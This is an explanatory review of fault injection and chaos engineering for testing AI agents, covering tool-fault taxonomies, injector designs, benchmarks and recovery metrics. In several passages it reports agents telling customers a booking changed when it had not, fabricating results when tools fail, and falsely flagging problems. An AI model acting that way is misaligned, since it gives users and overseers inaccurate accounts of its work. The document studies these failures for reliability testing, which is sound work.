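# Fault injection and chaos engineering in the evaluation of AI agents

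## Agents, tools and the practice of breaking systems on purpose

Fault injection tests a system by deliberately breaking one part of it and observing how the rest responds. Engineers have used it since the 1970s, when the first experiments shorted connections on a circuit board. Chaos engineering, developed later at large internet companies, breaks parts of a system in a controlled experiment, preferably on a live service that customers are using. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied both ideas to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling outside software. They make that software time out, return wrong data, disappear or change its interface, and then check whether the agent notices, finds the cause and recovers.

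### How an agent changes a flight

An agent is a language model running in a loop. *ChaosLLM*, a short 2025 workshop paper by Iannillo, describes the steps. The model chooses a tool and writes its inputs, a program runs the tool, and the output goes back to the model as new text. This repeats until the model has what it needs to answer. A tool call is one such request together with its reply. The program that runs the loop has many names in the literature, including scaffold, harness, framework and stack, but "agent software" is the plainest. This program can affect the results because it may retry a failed call before the model receives any output.

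Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking to a later flight on the same day. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes an airline, and *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the tools in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent would need three of these tools. It would fetch the booking with `get_reservation_details`, find later departures with `search_direct_flight`, and offer one to the customer. Once the customer agreed, it would call `update_reservation_flights` to update the airline's records. τ-bench's rules allow only one tool call at a time, so the model receives each result before it chooses the next step.

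The model sees only the text that the tools return, not the airline's records, and each of the three calls can fail differently. If the lookup times out, the agent has to decide whether to try again. If the search returns half a list, the agent may tell the customer that there is no later flight. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) uses nearly the same task with a customer who wants to keep a checked bag, and who could end up without it if a reply omits a fare condition. The update is the most dangerous of the three calls. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a test in which this call returns a success status but leaves the reservation unchanged.

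Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a client in the agent software connects to servers that offer tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* that such an agent is exposed to the failures of any distributed service, such as outages and delays. It also has to cope with replies that are well formed but false. The shared standard makes testing easier, because a program placed between client and server can disrupt any such agent's calls without changes to the agent or the tools.

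The loop needs examining as well as the model inside it, because the loop can also fail while every output looks plausible. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) note this in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, which treats the model, tools and memory as one closed-loop system. Such failures occur when the agent trusts an old note, skips a check or retries without limit.

### Benchmarks whose tools always work

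Most agent benchmarks test none of this. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) criticises established benchmarks for reporting how often an agent succeeds in a single run under idealised conditions, whereas a company with a travel-booking agent wants to know how many of a thousand bookings will go through when customers phrase things differently and services sometimes fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same complaint about single accuracy numbers from fixed environments. Benchmark designers have a decent reason for keeping the tools working. If a server is down on the day of the test, the agent's score drops for reasons unrelated to the agent, and nobody can reproduce the result. StableToolBench stores tool replies in advance to prevent this. But when the tools always work, the benchmark doesn't test the code and judgement an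 agent needs when tools fail.

Studies so far differ on how much the omission matters. Iannillo and colleagues gave 25 multi-step tasks to two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The average task-completion score was 8.08 out of 10 with working tools and 3.23 with injected faults. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts and error responses with a probability of 0.2 and found that most of their 15 models, which range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, kept close to their normal accuracy. The two studies used different models and different faults, and it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement. About nine in ten of the faults in the first study's mix recur on every call once they start, so retrying is useless. In both studies, the fault-free scores alone could not have shown how the models would perform with faults.

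### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), gave engineers their standard vocabulary for describing how systems fail. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error.

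In the airline's case, a programming mistake in the reservation system is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When an update request reaches the faulty code, the code marks the change as done without updating the record, and the system then contains an error. The tool fails when it returns a success status to the agent.

When one system depends on another, a failure in the second is a fault for the first. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat a failure of the MCP server as an external fault for the agent. The agent's working text now contains a false statement, which is an error. If the agent goes on to tell the customer that the flight is changed, it has failed too, but if it first reads the reservation back and finds the old flight there, the error goes no further. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures, and that an external fault does harm only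 if the system already has a vulnerability that lets it in. In a fault-injection test, the tester looks for that vulnerability by introducing an external fault and checking whether the agent stops it.

*Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection*, a 2016 survey by Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, describes software fault injection as a way to anticipate the worst that faulty software can cause. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of several agents working together, gives the usual reasons for injecting faults instead of waiting for real ones: many faults are too rare to wait for, too dependent on timing to reproduce, or too dangerous to allow on a live system. Testers can choose where and when an injected fault occurs, and can repeat it.

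### Chaos Monkey and the chaos experiment

The best-known tool of this sort is Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers in the live service of the video company Netflix. Netflix (2011) compared it to puncturing a tyre in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to check that the spare has air in it and to practise fitting it. The company ran the program in the middle of the working day with engineers standing by, so that they would discover weaknesses then rather than at three in the morning. It later added Latency Monkey, which delayed messages between services, and Chaos Gorilla, which simulated the loss of a whole group of data centres.

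The reasoning behind chaos engineering applies to any software with fallbacks. Programs that depend on other programs usually have a time limit for each request, a rule for retrying, and a fallback if retries fail. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), writing from Netflix in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, observe that engineers have less confidence in these parts than in the rest because they seldom run. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) cites a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of nonfatal errors.

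Chaos engineering soon moved from random destruction towards controlled experiments. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an online statement of the practice, sets out four steps and adds a duty to contain the harm. Netflix illustrates them with its bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. First, the engineers measure normal behaviour by the number of video streams that start each second, which rises and falls predictably over the day. Next, they hypothesise that if the bookmarks service fails, people will lose their place but will still be able to watch, so stream starts should hold steady. Then they inject the failure for only some viewers. In the 2019 version, the platform picks 1% of users at random and makes every bookmark request from them return an error, while another 1% serve as a control group. Last, the engineers compare the two groups and try to disprove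 the hypothesis.

To contain the damage, Basiri and colleagues run experiments on weekdays between nine and five. The platform stops an experiment early if it harms customers too much, and all experiments running at once may together affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region.

In 2017, Netflix said it took the risk of experimenting on paying customers partly because it could not build a full copy of its own system. Basiri and colleagues would run experiments in production even where a copy is possible, because simulated customers behave differently from real ones and a test environment always differs from the real one somewhere. They do make exceptions. For example, Netflix cannot switch off an entire Amazon region, so it redirects traffic as though the region had failed.

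### When the system under test is an agent

Conventional chaos tools such as Chaos Monkey test whether a system withstands a failure, so they are not enough on their own to evaluate how an agent responds to one. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) tests agents that manage computer clusters and scores their responses to faults. It describes these two kinds of testing as historically separate.

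Completion is a poor measure of an agent's health. When a server crashes, fewer streams start and an alarm goes off, but an agent can keep running, finish on time and give a polite but wrong answer. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, between 88% and 97% of runs with faults finished, depending on the model and the agent software, compared with 95% to 100% of runs without faults. An engineer tracking only completions would have seen a small drop, yet the score for the quality of the work fell by 60%, and by 57% when the comparison covered only runs that finished both with and without faults. Testers therefore have to check the result itself. Gupta inspects the simulated records at the end of a run, where the reservation must have the status "confirmed" and the right passenger's name.

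Agents vary from run to run even without injected faults. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the setting that controls random word choice at zero wherever the model allowed it, and still found only modest consistency across all 15 models. Their measure averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task gets 1, one that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five gets only 0.36. This variation is a serious problem for fault injection, because if an agent fails one run in five anyway, a single failure after an injected fault proves very little. Experimenters therefore need repeated clean runs of the same task as a control group. Iannillo and colleagues also route their comparison runs through the same fault injector with the faults turned off, so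 that the injector itself cannot explain the difference.

The variation also affects whether the fault occurs. A Netflix engineer who makes all bookmark requests fail knows that the failure will occur, but someone testing an agent cannot be sure, because the agent chooses its own calls and may never make the sabotaged one. In about 12% of the runs that Iannillo and colleagues set up to include faults, no fault occurred.

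Unlike a crashed server, an agent leaves a written record of what it did with a tool's reply. Iannillo's small 2025 study shows why this record is useful. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4, a smaller variant of it and o3, all now old models, on simple questions such as how to split a restaurant bill. With a tool that never replied, 15 of 45 runs still ended in the right answer. The transcripts showed that in all 15 the agent had worked out the answer without calling the broken tool. Without the transcripts, these runs could have been mistaken for recoveries.

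He and colleagues use transcripts to distinguish failures that have the same outcome by whether the agent saw contrary evidence before relying on false information. In the test where the update falsely reports success, one agent may announce the new flight and only afterwards read the unchanged reservation, while another reads the reservation first and makes the same false announcement anyway. Across four kinds of fault and five agent configurations, they found 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 runs and only afterwards in 27. Reading transcripts this closely is laborious, and automation helps only partly. The automatic methods they tried could detect that an agent had relied on a fault, but did not reliably find the moment when it first did.

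### Simulated airlines, and attackers

Almost none of this testing happens in production. The airline in τ-bench is simulated, and the customer support desk in Gupta's benchmark is a small data structure that the tools modify. *AgentCheck* (2026) uses a typical method, intercepting the tools' replies and changing them before they reach the agent. Iannillo describes *ChaosLLM* as fault injection inspired by chaos engineering, and that description fits these studies, which are not chaos experiments in Netflix's sense. They use runs without injected faults in place of a control group, and they have little need to limit the damage because a reset undoes it.

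Simulation is often the better choice for testing agents, because a tester can let an agent book the wrong flight a thousand times and know exactly what the records should contain afterwards. But simulation cannot establish how often failures will happen in real use. Even Iannillo and colleagues, who based their mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public software projects, warn that it reflects how often people report each kind of fault, not how often tools fail in use. A score from such a test is therefore much more useful for comparing two agents than for forecasting how many customers will miss their flights.

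These tests also provide little evidence about attackers. Avižienis and colleagues count malicious acts among system faults, but most of the work on agents leaves them out. Iannillo and colleagues cover only everyday problems such as misconfiguration, brief outages and malformed output, and Rabanser and colleagues also exclude adversarial attacks. A defender has to prepare for the worst case because an attacker looks for the one message that will make an agent misbehave, whereas tools break without intent and the question is how the agent copes with ordinary failures. *AgentCheck* covers both but keeps security faults in a separate family, and its results suggest that this is wise. Its five agent configurations, two using Gemini and one each using DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, passed 92% of the security cases but fewer than half of those in which a tool returned bad data.

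## What is broken, where and for how long

An agent's score under faults depends heavily on which faults the tester picks. A flight search that is down for a second tests a different ability from one that omits the evening departures without reporting an error, and an average over the two doesn't show how well the agent handles either. A test designer has to decide what the agent sees when a tool fails, how long the failure lasts, which call it affects, and whether the records behind the tool change as well.

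### Four kinds of fault

An *explicit* fault returns an error message. A *silent* fault returns a reply that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete, or falsely reports success. A *transient* fault clears by itself, so a retry can succeed. A *permanent* fault recurs on every call, so the agent has to find another route or stop. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) crosses these two distinctions in ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. The table applies this scheme to the airline agent's flight search, with ToolMaze's own error messages in the top row.

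| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The search returns "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" and works on the next call. | The search returns "410 Tool Permanently Removed" every time. |
| Silent | The search lists a flight that lands before it takes off, but a second search gives the right times. | The search gives impossible times however often the agent repeats it. |

When a fault is explicit, the agent can often tell from the message how to respond. A retry makes sense after "temporarily unavailable" but not after "permanently removed". Silent faults are harder to handle, and how much harder depends on how the reply is wrong. Most of ToolMaze's silent faults contain something a careful reader could catch, such as a contradiction, a missing field or a physical impossibility. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) instead changes a number by 20% to 60% or drops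 an item from a list. If a $200 fare comes back as $280, nothing in the reply reveals the error, and the agent can find it only by checking elsewhere. When there is nowhere else to check, a test like this penalizes the agent for lacking information it could not have had.

Iannillo and colleagues also separate timing failures, where a reply comes late or never, from content failures, where the reply is wrong or unusable. A tool that hangs doesn't fit any category in the table, because the agent receives neither an error nor a false reply. It becomes an explicit fault only if the agent software has a time limit and reports the timeout to the model. Iannillo and colleagues also place *intermittent* faults, which come and go in bursts, between transient and permanent ones in duration.

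### Which call, and what happens to the records

Kraishan breaks one call per run, in tasks made up of several user requests. The fault occurs on the first suitable call at or after step ⌊*T*/2⌋, where *T* is the number of requests, so in a task with five requests it can occur from step 2 onwards. Tasks usually need more calls than they have requests, so the faults came early, at a median of step 3, while the reference solutions took a median of 7 calls. Timeouts and wrong values occurred at a median of step 2, but missing tools and renamed parameters occurred at a median of step 5 because the injector had to wait for the agent to call a particular tool. Any difference in recovery between these faults may therefore be partly due to their timing.

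The wait also affects *exposure*, which is whether the injected fault reaches the agent. In Kraishan's trials, timeout faults fired 99% of the time and wrong-value faults 97%, but missing-tool faults fired only 71% of the time and renamed-parameter faults 74%, even though Kraishan took the target tool from the benchmark's own solution to each task. Kraishan excluded the 226 trials in which the planned fault never fired from the analysis.

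A tool's reply and the records behind it can go wrong separately. In *Bench2Robust*, a test framework from Amazon (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), explicit faults stop the tool from running, while silent faults let it run normally and alter only what the agent reads. An agent in these tests can always retry safely after an error message, because the failed call changed nothing.

A connection to a real service can break after an airline has changed a booking but before the confirmation reaches the agent. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) injects faults of this kind into software that files alerts and updates support tickets, and keeps a separate log of every change the target system makes. In 200 trials with crashes and repeated requests, three simple versions of the agent software each performed an action more than once in 117 trials. A fuller version never did. It had several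 safeguards, including a label on each action that let the target recognise a repeat.

When Xu switched off the step that checks the target's records after a crash, the software repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action, it could not tell whether the action had happened. Xu replayed 96 stored replies from two models, listed as glm-5-3-flash and deepseek-v4-1-flash, instead of running the models live, so the results concern the agent software and not a model's judgement. They still give testers a good reason to inspect the records, because an action performed twice can produce the same replies as an action performed once.

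### Inside an injector

MCP-Injector, the program that Iannillo and colleagues built for their experiment, sits between an agent and its tools. It looks like an MCP server to the agent and like a client to the real server. When the airline agent searches for later flights, for example, the injector *observes* the call by reading the tool's name and inputs. It then *decides* which fault to cause, if any, using a weighted list, a seeded random-number generator and the state of any fault already under way. It *acts* either by passing the call to the real search tool and altering the reply, or by skipping the tool and returning an error. It *records* what it did in a log, which the researchers use to check each run's exposure.

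The injector has six fault operators, each of which imitates one kind of failure. The right-hand column of the table gives each operator's share of the mix that the injector draws from.

| Operator | What the agent receives | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | A reply with small character changes in about 8% of its words | 1.4% |
| Incorrect output | A reply with about 35% of its words replaced by random values of the same type | 13.7% |
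| Invalid output | A reply of the wrong data type, such as a whole number instead of text | 4.0% |
| Explicit error | An error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Delayed response | A reply that arrives after an extra 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| Silent drop | Nothing, because the call hangs | 8.2% |

The researchers chose the strength of these faults by judgement. A 30-second delay is half the connection's time limit, so it is disruptive but the reply still arrives. They kept the share of replaced words well below 100% because a completely garbled reply would usually fail to parse, which is a different kind of fault.

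The six operators do not cover some kinds of failure. The injector simulates error messages and hangs without passing the call to the real tool, so it cannot reproduce Xu's case, in which an action completes but its confirmation is lost. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that the operators also omit truncated replies, partly missing results and changed interfaces.

A schedule determines how long each fault lasts. A permanent fault affects every later call, and a transient fault affects only one. An intermittent fault lasts for a random number of calls and affects each with some probability. A fixed random seed makes the draws repeatable, so an agent that makes the same sequence of calls gets the same faults. But models vary from run to run, and if the agent's calls change, the faults can change too.

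In most runs, every tool failed in the same way from the first call to the last, so the agent had no working tool to switch to. This happened because the injector draws a fault at the first tool call, permanent faults carry 91.3% of the weight in that draw, and every fault on the list applies to all tools. These persistent failures probably explain much of the 60% fall in the quality of the agents' work.

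The mix of faults that agents meet can also differ from the mix specified. In the log, permanent incorrect output had 12.5% of the weight but made up 28.9% of the 1,905 faults that fired. Agents kept calling tools whose wrong replies looked like successes, and met an average of 7.5 faults in such runs, compared with 4.2 when the tools returned permanent errors.

Intermittent faults almost vanished, for a reason that lies in the mathematics. The original design alternates between a working and a faulty state. If *a* is the chance per call of becoming faulty and *d* the chance of recovering, the tool is faulty for a share *a*/(*a* + *d*) of the time. The researchers fixed *d* at 0.3 and chose *a* to make this share match the proportion of intermittent cases in the bug reports they had collected:

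*a* = 0.3 × (intermittent reports ÷ permanent reports)

For explicit errors this gives *a* = 0.3 × 669/9,075, or about 0.022, which would make a tool faulty about 7% of the time. The finished program instead treats *a* as the chance that any single call fails while the fault is in force, which lasts about 4.3 calls on average. The expected number of failures per episode is then about 0.1, so at least nine in ten episodes have no failures. Intermittent faults had 8% of the weight but fired 6 times in the whole experiment. The researchers report this and note that they cannot draw conclusions about transient or intermittent faults from so few cases.

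### Where the mix of faults came from

Most testers choose their mix of faults by hand. Iannillo and colleagues derived the weights for their mix from problems people had reported with real MCP servers. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 public software repositories from two directories of such servers, and took up to 200 recent issues (public reports of problems or requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from each repository. After they removed duplicates, build problems and non-English threads, 57,240 threads remained.

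GPT-4o then labelled each thread with a kind of failure and a duration. To check how reliable such labels could be, two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 threads, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.93 for the kind of failure and 0.80 for its duration.

Of the 57,240 threads, 14,829 described failures, but 1,005 of these were excluded because the kind or duration was unclear. Each fault's weight is its share of the remaining 13,824 threads. For example, 9,075 threads described a permanent explicit error, so that fault has a weight of 65.6%. Altogether, 91.3% of the faults are permanent, 8.0% are intermittent and 0.75% are transient. Explicit errors of any duration make up 71.2%.

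These figures are much better than guesses about which faults exist, but they are poor evidence of how often each one occurs. People rarely file a bug report about an outage that ends within seconds, but a tool that fails every time is eventually reported. Iannillo and colleagues accept that issue trackers over-represent persistent, reproducible faults, and therefore call the result a stress profile. They find some support in a study of 18 space missions, where 61.4% of 520 software faults were of the kind that recurs reliably, but neither source measures how often calls fail. A year earlier, Iannillo had written in the *ChaosLLM* paper that most incidents in production are transient, but gave no data. If that is right, the mix is nearly the reverse of what a deployed agent meets, and it tells us more about agents whose tools are permanently broken than about agents facing ordinary, short-lived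 failures.

### Other places to break things

An injector at the tool call cannot reach everything an agent depends on. Agents that operate a web browser, for example, may have no separate tool for each website. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) therefore places a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, between the browser and the website. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the site, which lets it read and rewrite pages. It can delay a page, replace it with a server error or hold back the code that makes its buttons work, all without changing the site. Testers can trigger a fault at a particular address, on the third visit to a page or at a random moment. The method works even on websites whose code is not public.

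Some jobs are too dangerous or too private to test on real systems. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers professional work such as emergency triage by having a language model simulate the hospital's software. Faults are injected by adding rules to that model's instructions to return errors or incomplete data. By default, each run has two faults, spread out over the task, and each affects two calls in a row. All of them are transient, so retrying eventually works, but an agent that gives up after one retry may still fail. Writing a rule is far easier than building a hospital system, but it gives less control over the fault. The simulating model composes each faulty reply itself, so two agents with the same task may receive different ones.

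Faults can also occur in the language model's replies to the agent software. AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), intercepts the web traffic between the two and can cut a reply short, empty it or replace it with an error. This tests how the loop around the model handles altered replies. The tool comes with 65 ready-made faults and four basic schedules. A fault can occur once, on every call, with a 30% chance on each call, or on the first three calls only, as when a service briefly refuses requests because it has received too many. Software described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can break model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and records each fault in the same trace as the agents' normal work.

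### Random faults and fixed faults

The simplest schedule gives every call the same chance of failing. This resembles an unreliable service, but it makes agents hard to compare. If each call fails with probability *p*, an agent that makes *n* calls meets at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.2, the rate in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, this is 49% for three calls and 89% for ten. An agent therefore tends to meet more faults on longer tasks, or when it makes extra calls to check its work.

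Luck also affects the result after a fault occurs. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent that blindly retries everything looks robust if a random fault happens to vanish on the next call. Another agent may respond sensibly and still fail because the fault happens to persist. With enough repetitions the luck averages out, but the average still doesn't show whether the agent recognised what kind of problem it had.

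*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark with repeatable faults. It computes the seed for each possible fault from the task, the step and several other settings, and uses the same set of seeds for every method it compares. However, an agent that takes more steps still has more chances to encounter a fault.

Zhu and colleagues inject fixed faults instead of random ones. For each task, they choose in advance which tool will fail and write the exact reply it will return, so every model that reaches the fault reads the same words. An agent could miss a fixed fault by finishing the task with a different tool, so Zhu and colleagues attach the fault to a group of interchangeable tools. The first one the agent tries fails, and the others keep working. Two agents that start with different tools in the group therefore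 both encounter a fault and have a way around it. Any difference in what they do next comes from the agents or from their ordinary run-to-run variation, not from the injector.

Chen and colleagues' framework combines random faults with one of three fixed scenarios in each run. Every ordinary call has a 40% chance of failing, with at most five such faults in a run and no more than two in a row on the same tool. In the first scenario, the original route stays open, so retrying works. In the second, the framework blocks that route for the whole run, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool. In the third, it blocks every route, so the agent should stop and pass the problem on. The tester therefore knows the correct response before the agent starts. Chen and colleagues could use the third scenario only for training, because the benchmarks they built on give no credit for stopping.

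*AgentCheck* instead records every tool reply in an ordinary, successful run, then runs the agent again with one reply altered. The agent receives the recorded replies as long as it makes the same calls as before. Once its calls differ, they go to the real tools. A developer can repeat the same fault after changing the agent and see whether the change helped.

Fixed faults work well for comparing agents, but they test only the weaknesses that someone anticipated. Random faults are worth the extra noise when a team is looking for unknown weaknesses in its own agent, provided that the team logs which faults occurred.

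### What developers can use

*ChaosLLM*, from 2025, was an early fault injector for agents and is still a good example of a minimal one. It wraps each tool of an agent built with the LangChain toolkit in a thin layer of code, which can make the tool refuse calls, respond slowly, hang or return a wrong reply. The wrong reply can be either obvious garbage or a value that is slightly off. In Iannillo's runs with GPT-4, its smaller variant and o3, 37 of 45 still ended in the right answer when the tool returned garbage, because the agents ignored it and solved the problem themselves. When the value was only slightly off, 20 runs ended in the right answer. All the faults last for the whole run, so the program cannot be used to test whether an agent retries sensibly.

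Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a plugin for injecting tool faults, described in its *Chaos Testing* documentation. The developer adds one line to the agent and lists which tools should fail and how. Some effects cancel the call and return an error, such as a timeout or a network failure. Others let the tool run and then shorten, remove or corrupt parts of its reply. Each tool can have only one effect per test case, which makes it easier to trace a bad result to its cause. A single command combines every task with every fault and can add a clean run of each task. With clean runs included, two tasks and two faults produce six cases. The developer can also raise the share of corrupted values in steps from 0% to 100% to see when the agent breaks and whether it degrades gradually or collapses.

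The plugin can also damage the model's final answer, for instance by adding a confident claim of success when a booking tool has just timed out. This tests whatever comes after the agent, such as a program or an automatic grader that should notice the false claim. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because two of the three graders return it when no failure occurred, and a mediocre response to a real failure can earn it too. Strands Agents recommends reading the grader's reasons as well as the score, and comparing how much text the model processes with and without faults. A sharp rise usually means pointless retrying, and a sharp fall means the agent gives up too early.

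AWS, Amazon's cloud company, advises in *Regularly test degraded system performance* that teams run fault-injection experiments at least once a month. It also recommends a "game day" every three months, on which operations staff cause failures deliberately and practise responding to them. Before each experiment, the team should write down which fallback ought to take over, how much loss of service is acceptable and how long recovery may take. AWS warns that without such criteria the experiment is just an interesting demonstration. Unlike Netflix, it recommends keeping the regular experiments out of the live service. AWS gives no data for the monthly interval, which is a rule of thumb, and it sells the fault-injection service it recommends.

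AWS's *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* adds human delays and rejections, which the injectors above mostly miss. A manager may delay an approval, or another department may reject the agent's output, so the work fails even though every program is running properly. AWS advises turning each real incident into a permanent test and blocking any new version of the agent that handles failures worse than the last. A team that does this needs to repeat each test several times, or chance alone will block some good versions and let some bad ones through.

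## How noticing and recovery are scored

The simplest score compares how often an agent succeeds with faults and without them. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under faults by its accuracy in clean runs and cap the result at 1:

*R* = min(accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy in clean runs, 1)

If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks in clean runs and 68 when tools fail, *R* is 68/80, or 0.85. Dividing by clean accuracy avoids penalizing a weak agent for tasks it fails even in clean runs. But an agent that completes only 10 tasks in both conditions scores 1, so the ratio means little without the clean accuracy.

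The ratio compares totals, so an agent that loses five tasks to faults and gains five others by luck also scores 1. The cap lowers lucky results above 1 to 1 but leaves unlucky results below 1 unchanged, so an agent unaffected by faults will average slightly below 1 over many tests.

### Counting only the faults that arrive

Suppose the fault in the example above reaches the agent in only 40 of the 100 tasks. The agent completes 32 of those 40 in clean runs and 20 with the fault. It completes 48 of the other 60 either way. The total still falls from 80 to 68, but the ratio among exposed tasks is 20/32, or 0.625.

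If exposed tasks account for a share *e* of the agent's clean successes, and the ratio among those tasks is *r*, the overall ratio is 1 − *e*(1 − *r*). Here *e* is 32/80, or 0.4, and *r* is 0.625, so the overall ratio is 1 − 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.85. When *e* is small, the overall ratio is close to 1 even if the agent copes badly with the faults it meets.

This may have happened in the study by Rabanser and colleagues. They inject a fault into 20% of calls and write that the agent may then retry, but in the pseudocode in their appendix, the injector itself retries before the agent sees anything. It makes up to three attempts, which succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent would see a fault on 0.2 × 0.105 of its calls, or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls would see a fault in about 19% of its runs, compared with 89%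 if every injected fault reached it. If the experiments ran as the pseudocode does, the near-normal accuracy of most of the 15 models is weak evidence that the models themselves handle failures well.

A fault can also fire and change nothing. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server. One of their faults cuts a tool's output down to part of the data. It fired in 307 runs but had no effect in 84 of them, for instance because the output already had only one row. In 118 of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. Kaynar and colleagues keep all these runs in their results, so their figures probably understate the harm that a working fault does.

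Kraishan instead drops unexposed trials, but then the agent's own choices determine which trials count, and two agents may be scored on different sets of tasks. It is safer to report scores with and without these trials, along with each agent's exposure rate, and to compare exposed runs only with clean runs of the same tasks.

Scoring noticing and recovery requires a record of what the injector did. Xu's first trials of lost and delayed replies kept no record of which fault had occurred. Because a missing record doesn't prove that a fault took place, Xu marked those results as unknown and ran new trials with records.

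### Recovery rate and recovery cost

Zhu and colleagues build exposure into the main score of their ToolMaze benchmark:

recovery rate = exposed runs in which the agent recovered ÷ all exposed runs

An agent recovers if it retries successfully after a transient fault, finds another way to do the task, or stops when there is none. It can recover and still fail the task, for example by switching to a working flight search and then booking a seat for the wrong passenger.

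They also measure how efficiently the agent recovers. Let *c* be the number of tool calls the agent makes from the first faulty reply to the end of the task, and *m* the smallest number that would have been enough. For a successful run,

recovery cost = 1 − *m* ÷ max(*c*, *m*)

An agent that needed 4 calls and took 10 has a cost of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The cost would be 0 if it had taken 4, and a failed run always has a cost of 1. Zhu and colleagues can calculate *m* because they build each task as a graph of tools and list every valid route through it before writing the customer's request. The simplest tasks have one route and the most complex have six.

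The cost combines failure and inefficiency, which a user would want to know separately. An agent that always succeeds but makes twice as many calls as it needs has an average cost of 0.5, and so does an agent that fails half the time but is otherwise perfectly efficient. An airline would much prefer the agent that always succeeds. Each extra call an agent makes to double-check a reply also raises its cost, even though checking is the only way to catch some silent faults.

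The average recovery cost covers all runs, and those in which the fault never reached the agent count as 0. If half the runs are exposed to the fault and their average recovery cost is 0.6, the published average is 0.3. The recovery rate, by contrast, covers only exposed runs. Zhu and colleagues rank models by the average of task success, the recovery rate, and 1 minus the recovery cost. Since a failed task also receives the maximum recovery cost, task success affects two of the three scores.

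### Noticing, changing course and recovering

An agent that fails a task because of a fault may not have noticed the fault, or may have noticed it but found no way around it. Better checks on tool replies would help only with the first problem, and a spare tool would help only with the second. Kraishan therefore scores noticing and recovery separately, in 1,920 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. The trials use a standard model and a reasoning model from each family. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.

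| Measure | How Kraishan scores it |
|---|---|
| Detection | A model judge decides whether the agent treated the tool's reply as a problem. |
| Replanning | The agent's next action uses a different tool or different inputs from the call that failed. |
| Repetition | After the fault, the agent calls the same tool at least three times in a row. |
| Recovery | The records end in the same state as in a clean run of the same task by the same model. |
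| Extra effort | The number of steps, minus the average for the same model's clean runs of the task. |

Both the replanning score and the recovery score can credit an agent that missed the fault. If a flight search returns a wrong fare and the agent goes on to book, the booking counts as replanning because it differs from the faulty call, even though the agent noticed nothing. The replanning score is therefore informative for explicit errors but nearly meaningless for silent ones. Similarly, an agent that reads a wrong fare and repeats it to the customer counts as recovered, because the airline's records are intact.

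Within each type of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed the fault, though part of that difference came from some models being better at both noticing and recovering. The difference doesn't appear in the totals, where agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed a fault and in 55.7% of those in which they didn't. The totals obscure it because the fault that agents noticed least, a silently wrong value, was also among the easiest to recover from.

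To score detection, the judge reads one tool call, the tool's reply and what the agent wrote next. It isn't told whether the trial contains a fault. It also reads a call from the middle of each clean trial, to measure how often agents appear to report problems that don't exist. This rate was 26.8% among the 306 clean trials in which that call had worked. Detection rates should be compared with this baseline rather than with zero. For example, the 58.8% that Kraishan found for silently wrong values is only 32 percentage points above it.

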